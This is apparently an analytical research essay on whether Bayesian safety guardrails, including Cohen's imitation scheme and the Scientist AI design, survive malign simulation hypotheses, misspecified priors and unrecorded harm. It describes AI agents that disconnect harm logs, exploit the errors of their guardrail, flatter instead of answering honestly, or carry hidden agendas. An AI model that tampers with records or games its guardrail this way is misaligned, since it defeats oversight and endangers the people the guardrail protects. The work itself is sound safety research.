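In practice, the program can ask far fewer questions than the theorem allows. In their toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks restaurants for three fussy clients based on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quits when the evidence that the agency has misjudged their tastes reaches 100 to one. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions, which is no constraint on a run of 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, the program asked an average of 487 questions, about one for every 25 recommendations, and no client quit.

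It needed so few because the false models were simply wrong. A model that starts out as likely as the truth leaves the plausible set only after becoming 10¹⁴ times less likely than the leading models, which takes about 47 bits of evidence. Halving α adds only one bit. Evidence against models that keep making mistakes builds up quickly, so a very low cutoff requires little extra data to exclude them, but no evidence builds up against a perfect imitation until it deviates.

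### How many questions would malign theories cause?

Christiano constructed a bad case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. There are N equally likely hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of them true, and N decisions to make. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis implies that the correct action would be catastrophic, and the rest predict correctly. Because the hypotheses disagree on every decision and the program can't distinguish the dangerous decision from the false alarms, it has to ask the demonstrator every time. The number of questions grows as 1/P(i*), where P(i*) is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, so a prior of 10⁻⁶ leads to a million questions. Cohen agreed that no guarantee could improve on this number,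 but thought the case preposterous as a picture of the real world.

Kosoy showed how to do better by also assuming that the malign hypotheses have a combined prior of at most m and that the true one has a prior of at least p. In the simplest version, each prediction is 0 or 1 and each hypothesis makes definite predictions. The program discards hypotheses with a prior below p. At each step, it adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. It gives the answer with more weight only if that answer leads by more than m or no surviving hypothesis disagrees. Otherwise it asks. If the lead is more than m, the malign hypotheses cannot have changed the result.

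While the surviving weight is much larger than m, each question removes about half of it, so this stage takes roughly log₂(1/m) questions. After that, about m/p hypotheses can remain, and each question eliminates at least one. With the weights from the pump example, m = 10⁻² and p = 10⁻⁶, the first stage takes about seven questions and the second up to 10,000. The total is roughly the prior odds, far fewer than a million.

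Christiano accepted this for a demonstrator who behaves predictably. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the odds, because a treacherous hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear false prediction. That would mean 100 million questions here. Cohen was also wary of extending the argument to random behaviour, since probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum.

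These are worst cases, and they require many separate malign hypotheses. A single malign hypothesis with 10,000 times the truth's weight takes only one question to expose, as Cohen pointed out, provided that the true model is in the set when the two disagree. Cohen therefore thought it tolerable for the number of questions to be proportional to the odds. He also cared more about the long-run share of steps that need a human than about the total number of such steps.

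Christiano replied that a fixed budget of questions would run out. If the operators will answer a billion questions and two billion competent treacherous models each wait for a good opportunity, then the program will ask with a probability of at most one half on some of those opportunities. Cohen objected that the program doesn't ration its questions, since any deviation by a model in the set triggers one. This is true of the program as Cohen and colleagues define it, but it assumes that somebody is always there to answer.

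The number of questions depends mostly on the odds favoring the malign hypotheses over the truth. If they are 20 bits ahead, Kosoy's count gives about a million questions, which one person answering one a minute without a break could finish in two years. At 30 bits it would take about 2,000 years. At 100 bits, a gap to which Christiano gave significant probability, nobody could ever finish. He did not find a gap that size surprising. If the models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one ten-billionth of their length, and a smaller gap between the shortest intended model and the shortest treacherous one would be more surprising.

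Kosoy first answered that such odds would mean we were probably living in a malign simulation ourselves, but later withdrew this and proposed a different prior to remove the simulation hypotheses' advantage. Christiano was nervous about relying on a better prior because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless. If a prior wrongly favours a certain kind of universe, the agents it promotes come from such universes and probably share the bias. They would then aim at universes like their own, so their simulation hypotheses would compete less well with the true theory about ours. Neither argument includes an estimate of the gap.

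No one has tested the imitation scheme on a large model. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed using it to constrain agents trained by reinforcement learning, so that the agents could do only what the demonstrator might do. They said the scheme is intractable without approximation, so they could not evaluate it experimentally.

An agent can also ask for help without keeping a posterior. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that consults a mentor whenever its situation is unlike those it has seen. The paper proves that both the rate of questions and the average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor fall to zero over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible. Because the agent has no posterior, a simulation hypothesis has no weight to exploit. The proof instead assumes that what the agent learns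 in one situation carries over to similar ones. If it takes n dimensions to describe a situation, the limit on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten dimensions and a million steps, that is about 530,000 before constant factors, so the average shortfall would fall very slowly.

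## What if the true theory is missing, or harm is never observed?

Lowering the cutoff α helps only if the true theory has a nonzero prior. Otherwise its posterior stays at zero after any amount of data, and no cutoff brings it into the plausible set. A low cutoff also can't correct a theory that predicts every sensor reading perfectly but gives the wrong probability of harm.

### A predictor smaller than the world

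The guardrail runs on a computer that is part of the world the guardrail has to predict. An exact theory of the world would have to include that computer, with the theory running inside it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to an approach that Vanessa Kosoy developed, calls this problem irreflexivity: an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself. In *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski and colleagues prove a related result, that an agent embedded in its environment in effect faces a partly hidden world with infinitely many states.

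The theorem requires only that the true theory give the right probabilities for the observations and for harm, so the theory doesn't have to track every atom. A short theory might be enough for a sealed pump with one warning light. But in an open-ended setting, those probabilities depend on everything that can affect the data, including the guardrail's own decisions. To predict tomorrow's readings, for example, a theory has to predict whether the guardrail will let anybody run the pump today.

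A commenter on the introduction objected that one can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to run it. Suppose one function gives the size of the largest fully connected group of points in a network, and another gives the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but asking for the function's value on a fully connected network reveals which function is in use. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no list of hypotheses we could write down and learn from is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right for a guardrail, which has to compute the true theory's harm estimate as well as identify the theory.

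A predictor's errors do more damage if something in the world can foresee its predictions. In an example from the same introduction, Bob can bet on his answer to a yes-or-no question, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. There are two possible questions, and he has an even chance of being right about each. Omega can foresee his answers and always picks a question he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. An AI agent that had learned which actions its guardrail misjudges could exploit those errors in the same way.

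### A coin that no theory describes

Bengio and colleagues give a small example of a posterior that never settles. The observations are tosses of a fair coin, but the fair-coin theory has a prior of zero. The only theories with any weight are τ_p, on which heads has a probability p above one half, and τ_{1−p}, which has the opposite bias. Each starts at 0.5. After t tosses,

ln[P(τ_p | D_t) / P(τ_{1−p} | D_t)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] × (heads − tails).

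With p at 0.9, each head multiplies the odds by nine and each tail divides them by nine. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, a lead of about ten for one side is typical, which makes the odds about 3.5 billion to one. The predictor then assigns almost all its probability to the theory that the coin strongly favours that side, although the tosses have split roughly 55 to 45. Eventually the lead reverses, and the other theory gets almost all the probability. With probability one, each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

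Suppose harm occurs if the next two tosses differ. The true probability is 50%, but both biased theories give 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A guardrail with a 20% threshold approves the action at any cutoff, because no theory with positive weight gives an estimate above 18%.

### The closest wrong theory

The posterior wanders in this example because the two theories are equally far from the truth. The relevant distance is relative entropy,

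D(τ* ‖ τ) = Σ_z P_{τ*}(z) · ln[P_{τ*}(z) / P_τ(z)],

which is the average evidence against τ, in nats, that each observation supplies when τ* generates the data. It is 0.51 for both biased theories. For a theory that gives heads 60%, it is only 0.02, so if that theory joined the list with a prior of one in a million, it would typically overtake the others within about a hundred tosses.

Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in this sense. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a similar result for much larger families of theories. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends the analysis to data that depend on the past.

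The closest theory can predict the observations well. *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2020) summarises a bound that Shalizi proved under certain conditions. If the closest theory has a relative entropy of h per observation, then in the long run the predictor's probabilities for the next observation differ from the best possible ones by at most 2√h. If h is 0.0001, the difference is at most two percentage points.

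The limit doesn't cover harm that never appears in the observations, and even two percentage points can be a large error for a rare disaster. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, illustrate this with a predictor whose theories are all bell curves. Whatever the true distribution, it learns the correct mean and standard deviation. It then puts the chance of a result more than six standard deviations from the mean at about two in a billion, but the chance can be one in 36 under another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. They concede that anyone would soon notice such an extreme mismatch. A distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails is much harder to detect.

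Sometimes the data used to fit a model cannot reveal that the model is wrong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tests a method that computes a lower limit on the probability that every part of a system succeeds. The limit should hold about 95% of the time, and it held 94% to 96% of the time when the fitted model was correct. In another case, a standard model matched how often each part and each pair of parts succeeded, but it implied a 39% chance that every part would succeed when the true probability was 33%. The limit no longer held, even though the frequencies used to fit the model were the same in both cases.

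With dependent data, the predictions may never become good. Suppose a predictor assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and the coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the predictor gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side.

The closest theory can also depend on what the system does. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an AI agent that has a wrong model, learns from rewards, and chooses between honesty and flattery. The agent is certain to end up choosing honesty only if honesty is rewarded more than half the time and flattery less than half, so rewarding honesty more often than flattery isn't enough.

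### Could the closest theory be a simulation?

On average, no rival gains on the true theory, but if the true theory isn't on the list, a rival can steadily gain on the best ordinary theory. Suppose the best ordinary theory of the pump, T′, correctly gives a 90% chance of a burst but describes the sensor noise crudely. A simulation hypothesis, S′, describes the noise slightly better but gives a 0.1% chance of a burst. If they start with equal weight and T′ loses 0.001 nats to S′ with each reading, T′ falls to 10⁻⁸ of the weight of S′ after about 18,400 readings, or about five hours at one reading a second. Giving T′ a head start of 100 bits would add only about 19 hours.

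S′ might describe the data better because the agents in it reason well. They could study each reading and improve their imitation, so a predictor that can't represent the truth might approximate it best by working out what skilled imitators would do. S′ could then give the guardrail a false prediction about the burst and still be the closest theory, since one error hardly changes an average over thousands of readings.

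This is very speculative. The predictor has to carry out the agents' reasoning, so they can't use more computation than it has. Any learning method they use could also be on the list as a plain algorithm without agents, and that algorithm might well be shorter, as Cohen and Hutter argue for other malign hypotheses. I know of no reason to think the agents would usually have the advantage, and no one has demonstrated such a hypothesis arising in a real predictor.

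### Can anyone check that the true theory is there?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can verify realizability without already solving the safety problem. To confirm that the list contains the true theory, developers would have to show that the system can model the world correctly in every respect that matters for harm. For a system with open-ended uses, that is most of what they wanted the guarantee to establish. (LessWrong automatically rejected this note under its rule against machine-written text, so it is a draft and not a published post.)

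The objection goes too far in one respect, because a list can contain the true theory without anyone knowing which one it is. A list of all programs contains it if some program could generate the data. Engineers could defend a much shorter list for a pump with a few known ways to fail. But nobody can run all programs, and the objection seems right for a practical list that has to cover the whole world.

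The note also says that the bound has no approximately correct fallback. Bengio and colleagues don't offer one, but a small change to their proof gives a limited version. Suppose that no theory on the list is true, but that a theory k always gives the data at least e^(−B) times their true probability. The supermartingale argument then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(k | D_t) ≥ δ · e^(−B) · P(k) for every t.

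A cutoff below the right-hand side keeps k in the plausible set, so the guardrail's harm estimate is at least as high as k's. This helps if k is right about harm and its total error about the observations stays small. T′ loses a little with every reading, so its total loss eventually exceeds any fixed B.

Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial theories. Such bounds would help here too, because the prior would no longer need to give weight to a single model that gets everything right. The aim is sensible because an engineer can foresee a burst without a theory of the weather. But they list it as an open problem, so they have not yet answered the objection.

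Adding the missing theory once somebody thinks of it is not a simple fix either. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that an earlier proposal for admitting new hypotheses during learning loses the usual guarantee of converging on the truth, and offers a revised method that keeps a version of that guarantee.

### Brittle posteriors

Owhadi and colleagues study how much a posterior can change when the prior and the theories change slightly. They measure these slight changes by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For continuous data, they prove that arbitrarily small changes can move the posterior estimate of a chosen quantity across its whole range, however many observations there are. The theorem requires that the measurements be sufficiently precise and that the theories give very little probability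 to any tiny interval.

In one of their examples, the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 is estimated from a single reading of 0.5. The theories range from ones concentrated near 0 to ones concentrated near 1, and the estimate is 0.5. If readings in a very narrow interval around 0.5 are made a billion times less likely under every theory except those most concentrated near 1, the theories barely change. But the reading is now much more likely under the exceptions than under the other theories, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

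This doesn't contradict the harm bound, because cutting the gap requires knowing where the reading fell, and the guardrail fixes its theories and priors before the data arrive. Owhadi and colleagues reply that any worst-case study of priors uses the data. That is fair as a criticism of the posterior's stability, but the harm bound requires only that the true theory keep enough weight, which it does in any fixed countable list that includes it with a positive prior.

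A countable list of theories rules out one kind of failure. Sullivan (2015), in *Bayesian Brittleness*, cites an example by the statistician David Freedman in which the data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 but the posterior converges on 3/4. The prior in that example covers a continuum of theories, so the true one can be within its range without having positive weight of its own. A countable list can still describe continuous data, so countability doesn't prevent brittleness in general. Owhadi and colleagues find that inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but they warn that it can also be brittle with fine-grained digital versions of continuous data.

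Brittleness matters more when the true theory is missing. A theory with a narrow gap can be almost identical to the truth in total variation, but a single reading in the gap divides its weight by a billion. A list that contains such a theory may therefore still lose it. But Owhadi and colleagues show that moving an arbitrarily small weight ε onto the truth can make the posterior converge on it, given enough independent data. A guardrail that must be safe before the posterior converges would need a cutoff below δ · ε.

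### Harm that happened and harm that was recorded

Even a theory that predicts every observation correctly can be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues allow a theory's harm probability to be any function of the theory, the proposed action and the past data. If the observations include whether harm occurred, they can provide evidence against a theory that predicts harm incorrectly. But if a language model instead judges harm from a description of the outcome, two theories that make the same predictions about every observation and differ only about harm will keep their prior odds forever.

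Recording harm doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an incident log records every burst. In the theory about actual harm, τ*, H equals 1 when the pump has burst, and in the theory about recorded harm, τ†, H equals 1 when the log records a burst. The odds between the two theories stay at their prior value for as long as the log is accurate.

The theories make different predictions about an action such as disconnecting the log and then running the pump at full pressure. Suppose the chance of harm is 90% under τ* and 0.1% under τ†. If both theories are in the plausible set, the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues point out that both stay in the set for as long as the recording works with a probability that approaches one as α approaches zero.

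After the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose somebody disconnects the log, the pump bursts and no entry appears. The theory τ* gave an empty log a 10% chance, because it assumes that the log is accurate, and τ† gave it 99.9%. The odds move tenfold towards τ†. If the two theories started with equal weight, after eight such incidents τ* would have only 10⁻⁸ of the weight of τ†. The aim must therefore be to prevent the first failure. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if τ* counts tampering itself as harm, an AI system could avoid a first instance of tampering at every step.

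A better theory would model the log as an instrument that can fail. It would predict the empty log as well as τ† does, but still assign a 90% probability to harm. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish between a source making a claim and the claim being true. But it is hard to get a system to report the harm itself rather than what the log will show. In a post introducing the guardrail paper, one of Bengio's co-authors agreed that obtaining the harm estimates probably involves solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when humans can't check it.

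### What counts as harm in a simulation?

The real-pump theory T and the simulation hypothesis S agree about all the data as long as the imitation is exact, just as τ* and τ† agree as long as the log is accurate.

S gives a low estimate because it predicts that the pump won't burst, so a burst would be strong evidence against it. Another simulation hypothesis, S₀, could make identical predictions to T, including the burst and the injured engineers, but still give every action a harm probability of zero because, under S₀, everything happens inside a computer. No observation could favor T over S₀. If S₀ had enough prior weight to exclude T from the plausible set, the guardrail could approve the action even if no simulator changed the data.

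Whether S₀ is wrong about harm depends partly on what counts as a real injury. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that simulated things are real, which would make it natural to count injuries to simulated people. In *Illusory World Skepticism*, Schneider replies that "real" is ambiguous, and that a simulation designed to deceive its inhabitants is still an illusion even if simulated objects exist in a metaphysical sense. Neither position settles what a safety rule should count as harm, and the theorem applies under either choice because it uses whatever harm probability a theory supplies.

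If the predictor is in the simulation that S₀ describes, then S₀ is the true theory, and the theorem bounds harm as S₀ defines it. A harm bound of zero would then be correct even if the simulated engineers were injured. Wyeth's earlier view, described in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, was that a predictor isn't under attack if it takes seriously a genuine chance of being simulated. That may be right about which theory deserves weight, but whose injuries the guardrail should prevent is a separate question, and the engineers want to avoid being hurt whether or not their pump is simulated.

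Developers could define harm as injury to the people around the pump, whatever those people are made of. S₀ would then have to give the same 90% as T, and a simulation hypothesis could give a low estimate only by predicting that nobody gets hurt. But to apply this definition, the guardrail would need to identify the pump and the people in every theory, including theories that describe them as patterns in another civilisation's computer. Defining harm by camera images or log entries would be easier, but then an agent could make a burst count as harmless by disconnecting the log.

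## Does the 2026 Scientist AI safety argument avoid the problem?

In the Scientist AI design, a neural network estimates the probability of harms stated in ordinary language, such as "the pump bursts". Bengio and colleagues describe the design and prove a safety theorem for it in their 2026 paper, which LawZero, the nonprofit that develops the system, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The theorem limits the chance that training gives the network a hidden agenda, but it does not limit the weight of simulation hypotheses in the posterior that the network learns to approximate. If a simulation hypothesis dominates that posterior, the guardrail can approve a dangerous action even when the theorem holds.

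### From records to a posterior

Training uses a fixed dataset D_n, a sequence of n statements taken to be true. Before training, a program sorts the raw sources into two kinds of record. Measurements, the outputs of computations and proved results count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source made a claim. An example is "The maintenance firm wrote on 3 May that the pump is sound." "The pump is sound" is a separate statement with its own probability. This sorting is meant to keep the network from absorbing the errors and goals of the people who wrote its data.

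This helps against liars, but a simulation hypothesis doesn't have to include any. If agents are simulating a pump, the simulated gauge really did show the recorded pressure.

A theory in this design is a causal model, a program that takes the name of any statement and returns a rule that makes it true or false, depending on other statements and random noise. The prior P_0 must give every causal model some weight, and Bengio and colleagues suggest one that favours short descriptions. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio simply assumes that somebody supplies "a fairly uninformed flat prior". Conditioning the prior on the data gives the target posterior,

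P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n).

The network, called the Predictor (Q), answers questions of the form "how probable is y, given x?" Its training minimises a loss that is zero only if every answer agrees with P_n. The training must not reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with current assistants, which developers train to please people and so, in effect, to care about the consequences of their outputs.

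### Answering or staying silent

The guardrail compares two of the Predictor's harm estimates, one for releasing an answer and one for withholding it. It uses log-odds, logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)], and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. If H is the harm and c the context, the increase is

max{0, logit Q(H | c, answer released) − logit Q(H | c, answer withheld)}.

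Because Q approximates P_n, each estimate is a posterior average, not a maximum over a set of plausible theories. A simulation hypothesis with high posterior probability can therefore outweigh the true theory in that average, as it did in the pump example.

Comparing an answer with silence does change the calculation. Suppose an engineer will run the pump at full pressure only if the Predictor answers that the pump will probably hold. The guardrail withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of a burst relative to silence, an increase of 0.69 in the log-odds. The true theory T again has a posterior of 0.0001, and the simulation hypothesis S has the rest. Under T, the pump has a 90% chance of bursting if it runs.

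| Forecasts | Average if released | Average if withheld | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T gives 0.1% if the pump stays off; S gives 0.1% either way | 0.00109 | 0.001 | 0.09 | Released |
| T gives one in a million if the pump stays off; S gives one in a million either way | 0.000091 | 0.000001 | 4.5 | Withheld |
| As in the row above, but S gives 1% if the pump stays off | 0.000091 | 0.01 | 0 | Released |

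In the middle row, a burst is normally so rare that T's small contribution multiplies the odds by 91. A fixed 5% threshold would not have been triggered, so the 2026 guardrail can be considerably more cautious than a plain average.

That advantage disappears in the bottom row, where the simulators might burst the pump themselves if the Predictor stays silent, much as the simulators in Matolcsi's story would stage regret after a war. Silence then looks more dangerous than answering. If S puts the chance of a burst after silence at 50%, the guardrail releases the answer even when S has only twice T's weight. When the average was compared with a fixed threshold, S needed about 17 times T's weight for the answer to be released.

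Bengio and colleagues state that their comparison assumes withholding is the safe option, and that other cases need a separate analysis. Withholding is safe in the pump case. S incorrectly predicts that it is unsafe, but that forecast still enters the average.

### What the theorem bounds

The theorem is about Predictors that fall short of P_n. For a Predictor Q that the developers deploy behind its own guardrail, define the excess risk as

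a(Q) = max{0, logit P_n(H | Q deployed) − logit P_n(H | no answers at all)}.

Q is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit the developers choose. This limit covers the whole run of answers, whereas the guardrail's trigger applies to each answer separately.

Training involves chance, for instance in the network's starting values, so it produces a probability distribution over Predictors. Let ν_0 be the distribution before training and ν_t the distribution after t steps. Sort all Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step

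ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

To prove it, split the probability by band:

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ_B ν_t(dangerous | B) · ν_t(B)
≤ Σ_B C_bad · ν_0(dangerous | B) · ν_t(B)
≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ_B ν_t(B).

The last sum is 1 because every Predictor belongs to exactly one band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

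The algebra is easy, so the argument depends on the two factors being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. To allow this harm, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and errors made by a single network are unlikely to be independent.

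They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Nobody can compute either factor in practice. Researchers could search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

### Danger measured by the posterior

Both probabilities in a(Q) come from P_n, so a burst counts as a danger only to the extent that P_n expects it. In the top row of the table, releasing the answer adds 0.09 to the log-odds of a burst according to P_n. If that is the only answer, a Predictor identical to P_n is safe for any A_safe above 0.09. Under the true theory, releasing the same answer adds 9.1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a burst by about 9,000.

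Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that P_n must itself be an adequate guardrail, and state this as a further assumption, a(P_n) ≤ A_safe. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee this, because small increases can compound. Ten answers that each fall just short of doubling the odds of harm could together raise them almost a thousandfold. Predictors with a very low loss closely resemble P_n, so if the assumption failed, most of them could be dangerous and R_shell could be near 1.

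An appendix gives a simpler result without the two factors. With enough computation, Q approaches P_n, so Q's excess risk approaches a(P_n), which is acceptable by assumption. Bengio and colleagues call accuracy and the adequacy of P_n the "irreducible burden" of their safety argument.

However, P_n also supplies the probabilities in a(P_n). A posterior dominated by S can meet the condition because S predicts no harm from answering. The theorems do not settle whether P_n reflects the real hazards, which the 2026 paper describes as "a separate, credible question".

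The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare does not apply to a bad posterior. To be dangerous, a Predictor that departs from P_n has to get all 10,000 chatbot judgements wrong in a coordinated way. If S dominates P_n and forecasts that all those conversations are harmless, P_n itself makes all of these errors, and a Predictor that copies it perfectly repeats them with zero loss.

Bengio and colleagues set deliberate tampering aside. They list as a separate concern that "the prior P_0 or the data-collection process might themselves be engineered" to steer the system towards harm. On manipulated data they write: "Excluding such data-selection attacks lies outside the scope of the present analysis." Malign hypotheses don't fit either exclusion well, because nobody has to engineer the prior or the data. Developers could in good faith choose a prior that favours short descriptions, and on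 Christiano's argument the agents inside some short theories would exploit it.

They also expect that models capable of sustaining a difficult harmful plan are a small fraction of all causal models. That may be true if we count models, but a prior that favours short descriptions can put most of its weight on a few of them.

### Could the other requirements exclude S?

Formally, consequence-invariance requires a Predictor's answers to stay the same when future outcomes are relabelled in any way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's forecast. If the prior treats up and down alike, an invariant Predictor cannot steer the number towards +5 from both above and below, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it towards −5.

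They prove that P_n is always invariant in this sense. But the proof works for any prior, including one that heavily favours S. If the pump is far more likely to hold than to burst under S, swapping the two outcomes changes the prior probabilities. The swap is therefore not an allowed relabelling, and invariance places no limit on that forecast.

The agents in S can meet a different requirement that looks more promising, which is that every statement about the future must follow the same mechanism as some statement about the past. This requirement expresses the idea that the laws of nature don't change with time. The agents can follow one rule throughout, such as "imitate the pump unless the answer matters", so that only the circumstances change when they deviate.

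The fixed dataset can delay the correction of a mistake. If a released answer leads to a burst, the report of the burst enters the dataset only for a later training run. Until then, the Predictor's answers can reflect the burst only when the question's context mentions it. An operator with a thousand similar pumps would have to add the report to every question about the other 999.

### Would the explanations reveal a malign theory?

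In a second appendix, Bengio and colleagues answer the worry that the target posterior might be a malicious agent. They point out that conditioning on data gives P_n no goal, so it can contain models of malicious agents without being one itself. This is right, but Christiano's argument needs agents only in the theories. They also argue that if a malicious-agent explanation dominated the posterior, "it would be detectable by querying Q's explanations for the data" and would raise the estimate of harm.

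The first reassurance has some merit. The Scientist AI represents unobserved causes as named statements, so an operator can ask for the probability that agents running a simulation produced the records. If simulation hypotheses hold 99.99% of the posterior, an accurate Predictor should output 99.99%, even if that probability is spread over thousands of them. An operator can't check this directly with a predictor that only continues a stream of bits.

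The explanations that accompany ordinary answers are less likely to reveal S. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements about unobserved facts that might help answer the question, and Q estimates whether they are true. For the pump, these statements would probably concern seals and cracks. The agents in S could choose these hidden facts as well as the visible readings. In one version of S, the casing is intact and a faulty sensor caused the warnings, so the explanation for the low risk would look like an ordinary engineer's report.

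Asking about simulators directly avoids this, provided that the Predictor interprets the question correctly. A causal model can contain a process that plans and deceives even if no statement in the model calls that process an agent. Bengio and colleagues rely on surrounding evidence to determine what a statement means. A statement such as "the casing is cracked" has plenty of such evidence, including measurements, repair records and translations of the same claim, but a statement about simulators outside the observable world has hardly any. They concede that the network may encode beliefs it cannot express in words, and that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

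Even if the operators get the answer 99.99%, they have learned either that the prior is faulty or that they probably live in a simulation, and the simulators might be harmless historians. They still don't know whether it is safe to run the pump.

### Would a malign theory raise the estimate of harm?

The second reassurance is that if a posterior models a malicious agent and fits its effects, it "assigns that agent's harms high probability". The guardrail would then become more cautious as the malicious-agent theory gained weight.

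This works for a saboteur. Suppose somebody has found loose bolts on the pump, and one theory, with 20% of the posterior, is that an intruder loosened them. If the chance of a burst under that theory is 95%, the theory adds 19 percentage points to the average probability of a burst. Under that theory, the intruder acts in the same world where the burst happens.

The agents in S produce the world that S describes, and in that world the pump holds. They want someone who relies on the Predictor to run a real cracked pump, which exists only if T is true. The harm they want therefore appears in T's forecast, which has a weight of 0.0001, and not in S's, so putting more weight on S lowers the harm estimate. Learning the agents' effects from data doesn't help either, because a perfect imitation has had no visible effects so far.

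Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues insist that if the evidence supports a hidden strategic actor, that possibility must contribute to the harm estimate. S does contribute, but by an amount close to zero.

The theorem is more useful against a malicious process that arises in the network's own weights and makes Q approve answers that P_n would withhold. It also covers a Predictor that gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than P_n does. In both cases Q differs from P_n, which adds to its loss. But if P_n itself gives S that weight, Q has to match it to reach zero loss.

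### Do named statements remove the simulation's advantage?

In the Scientist AI design, the name of each statement provides much of the information needed to locate the predictor's data. In Christiano's argument, an ordinary theory needs many bits to specify that location. A causal model that receives "gauge 7 read 3.2 bar at noon on 3 May" only has to return a rule for whether this is true. If we remove the bits used to pick out the data stream from both sides of the earlier toy count, the simulation hypothesis goes from 20 bits shorter than ordinary physics to 60 bits longer. The prior odds would then be about 10^18 to one against it.

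This argument may be the design's best defence, although Bengio and colleagues don't make it. It depends on names adding nothing to a program's length. To connect a sentence about gauge 7 with the laws of physics, a program needs some account of what the words mean, and that account could be long. A theory could shorten it by referring to beings who already understand the language. For T these would be human speakers, and for S they could be the simulators. Either way, the theory must specify where to find them, which adds back part of the length needed to locate the data.

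The design also gives each record i a selection variable X_i that identifies which statement was chosen for the dataset. The evidence is that the collectors chose these statements and that the statements are true. The training data of a powerful AI system are an unusual sample of all true statements. Agents who imitate only the data behind important decisions might predict that sample better than an ordinary theory with a crude account of data collection.

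Even a slight advantage of this kind would add up. If S gave each selection a probability 1% higher than T did, 10,000 records would multiply the odds in favour of S by about 10^43, a gain of 144 bits, which is more than enough to cancel a 60-bit disadvantage. However, a better ordinary theory could model the engineers and companies that assembled the data and gain the same advantage without positing simulators.

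If the prior instead gives the selections the same probability under every theory, they cancel out and no theory gains probability from them. The 2026 paper leaves this choice open. Its causal models provide rules for the statements but not the selections, yet a model counts as correct only if conditioning the prior on it gives the right probabilities for both. Realizability therefore also requires a correct account of how the dataset was produced.

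None of this affects Matolcsi's version of the argument, because his oracle counts simulations and already receives its questions in words.

### The 2025 paper's reply to Christiano

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier description of the design, cites Christiano's 2016 post and gives two reasons to doubt that theories with hidden agendas would get much weight. First, building an agent with goals into a causal model takes extra bits, which lower the model's prior. Second, the agent's planning uses computation, which leaves less for predicting the data. Bengio and colleagues add that this threat needs more research.

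The point about extra bits applies to an ordinary theory with a schemer added to it. In Christiano's argument, the agents evolve from the simple laws that the program specifies, so nobody has to add them.

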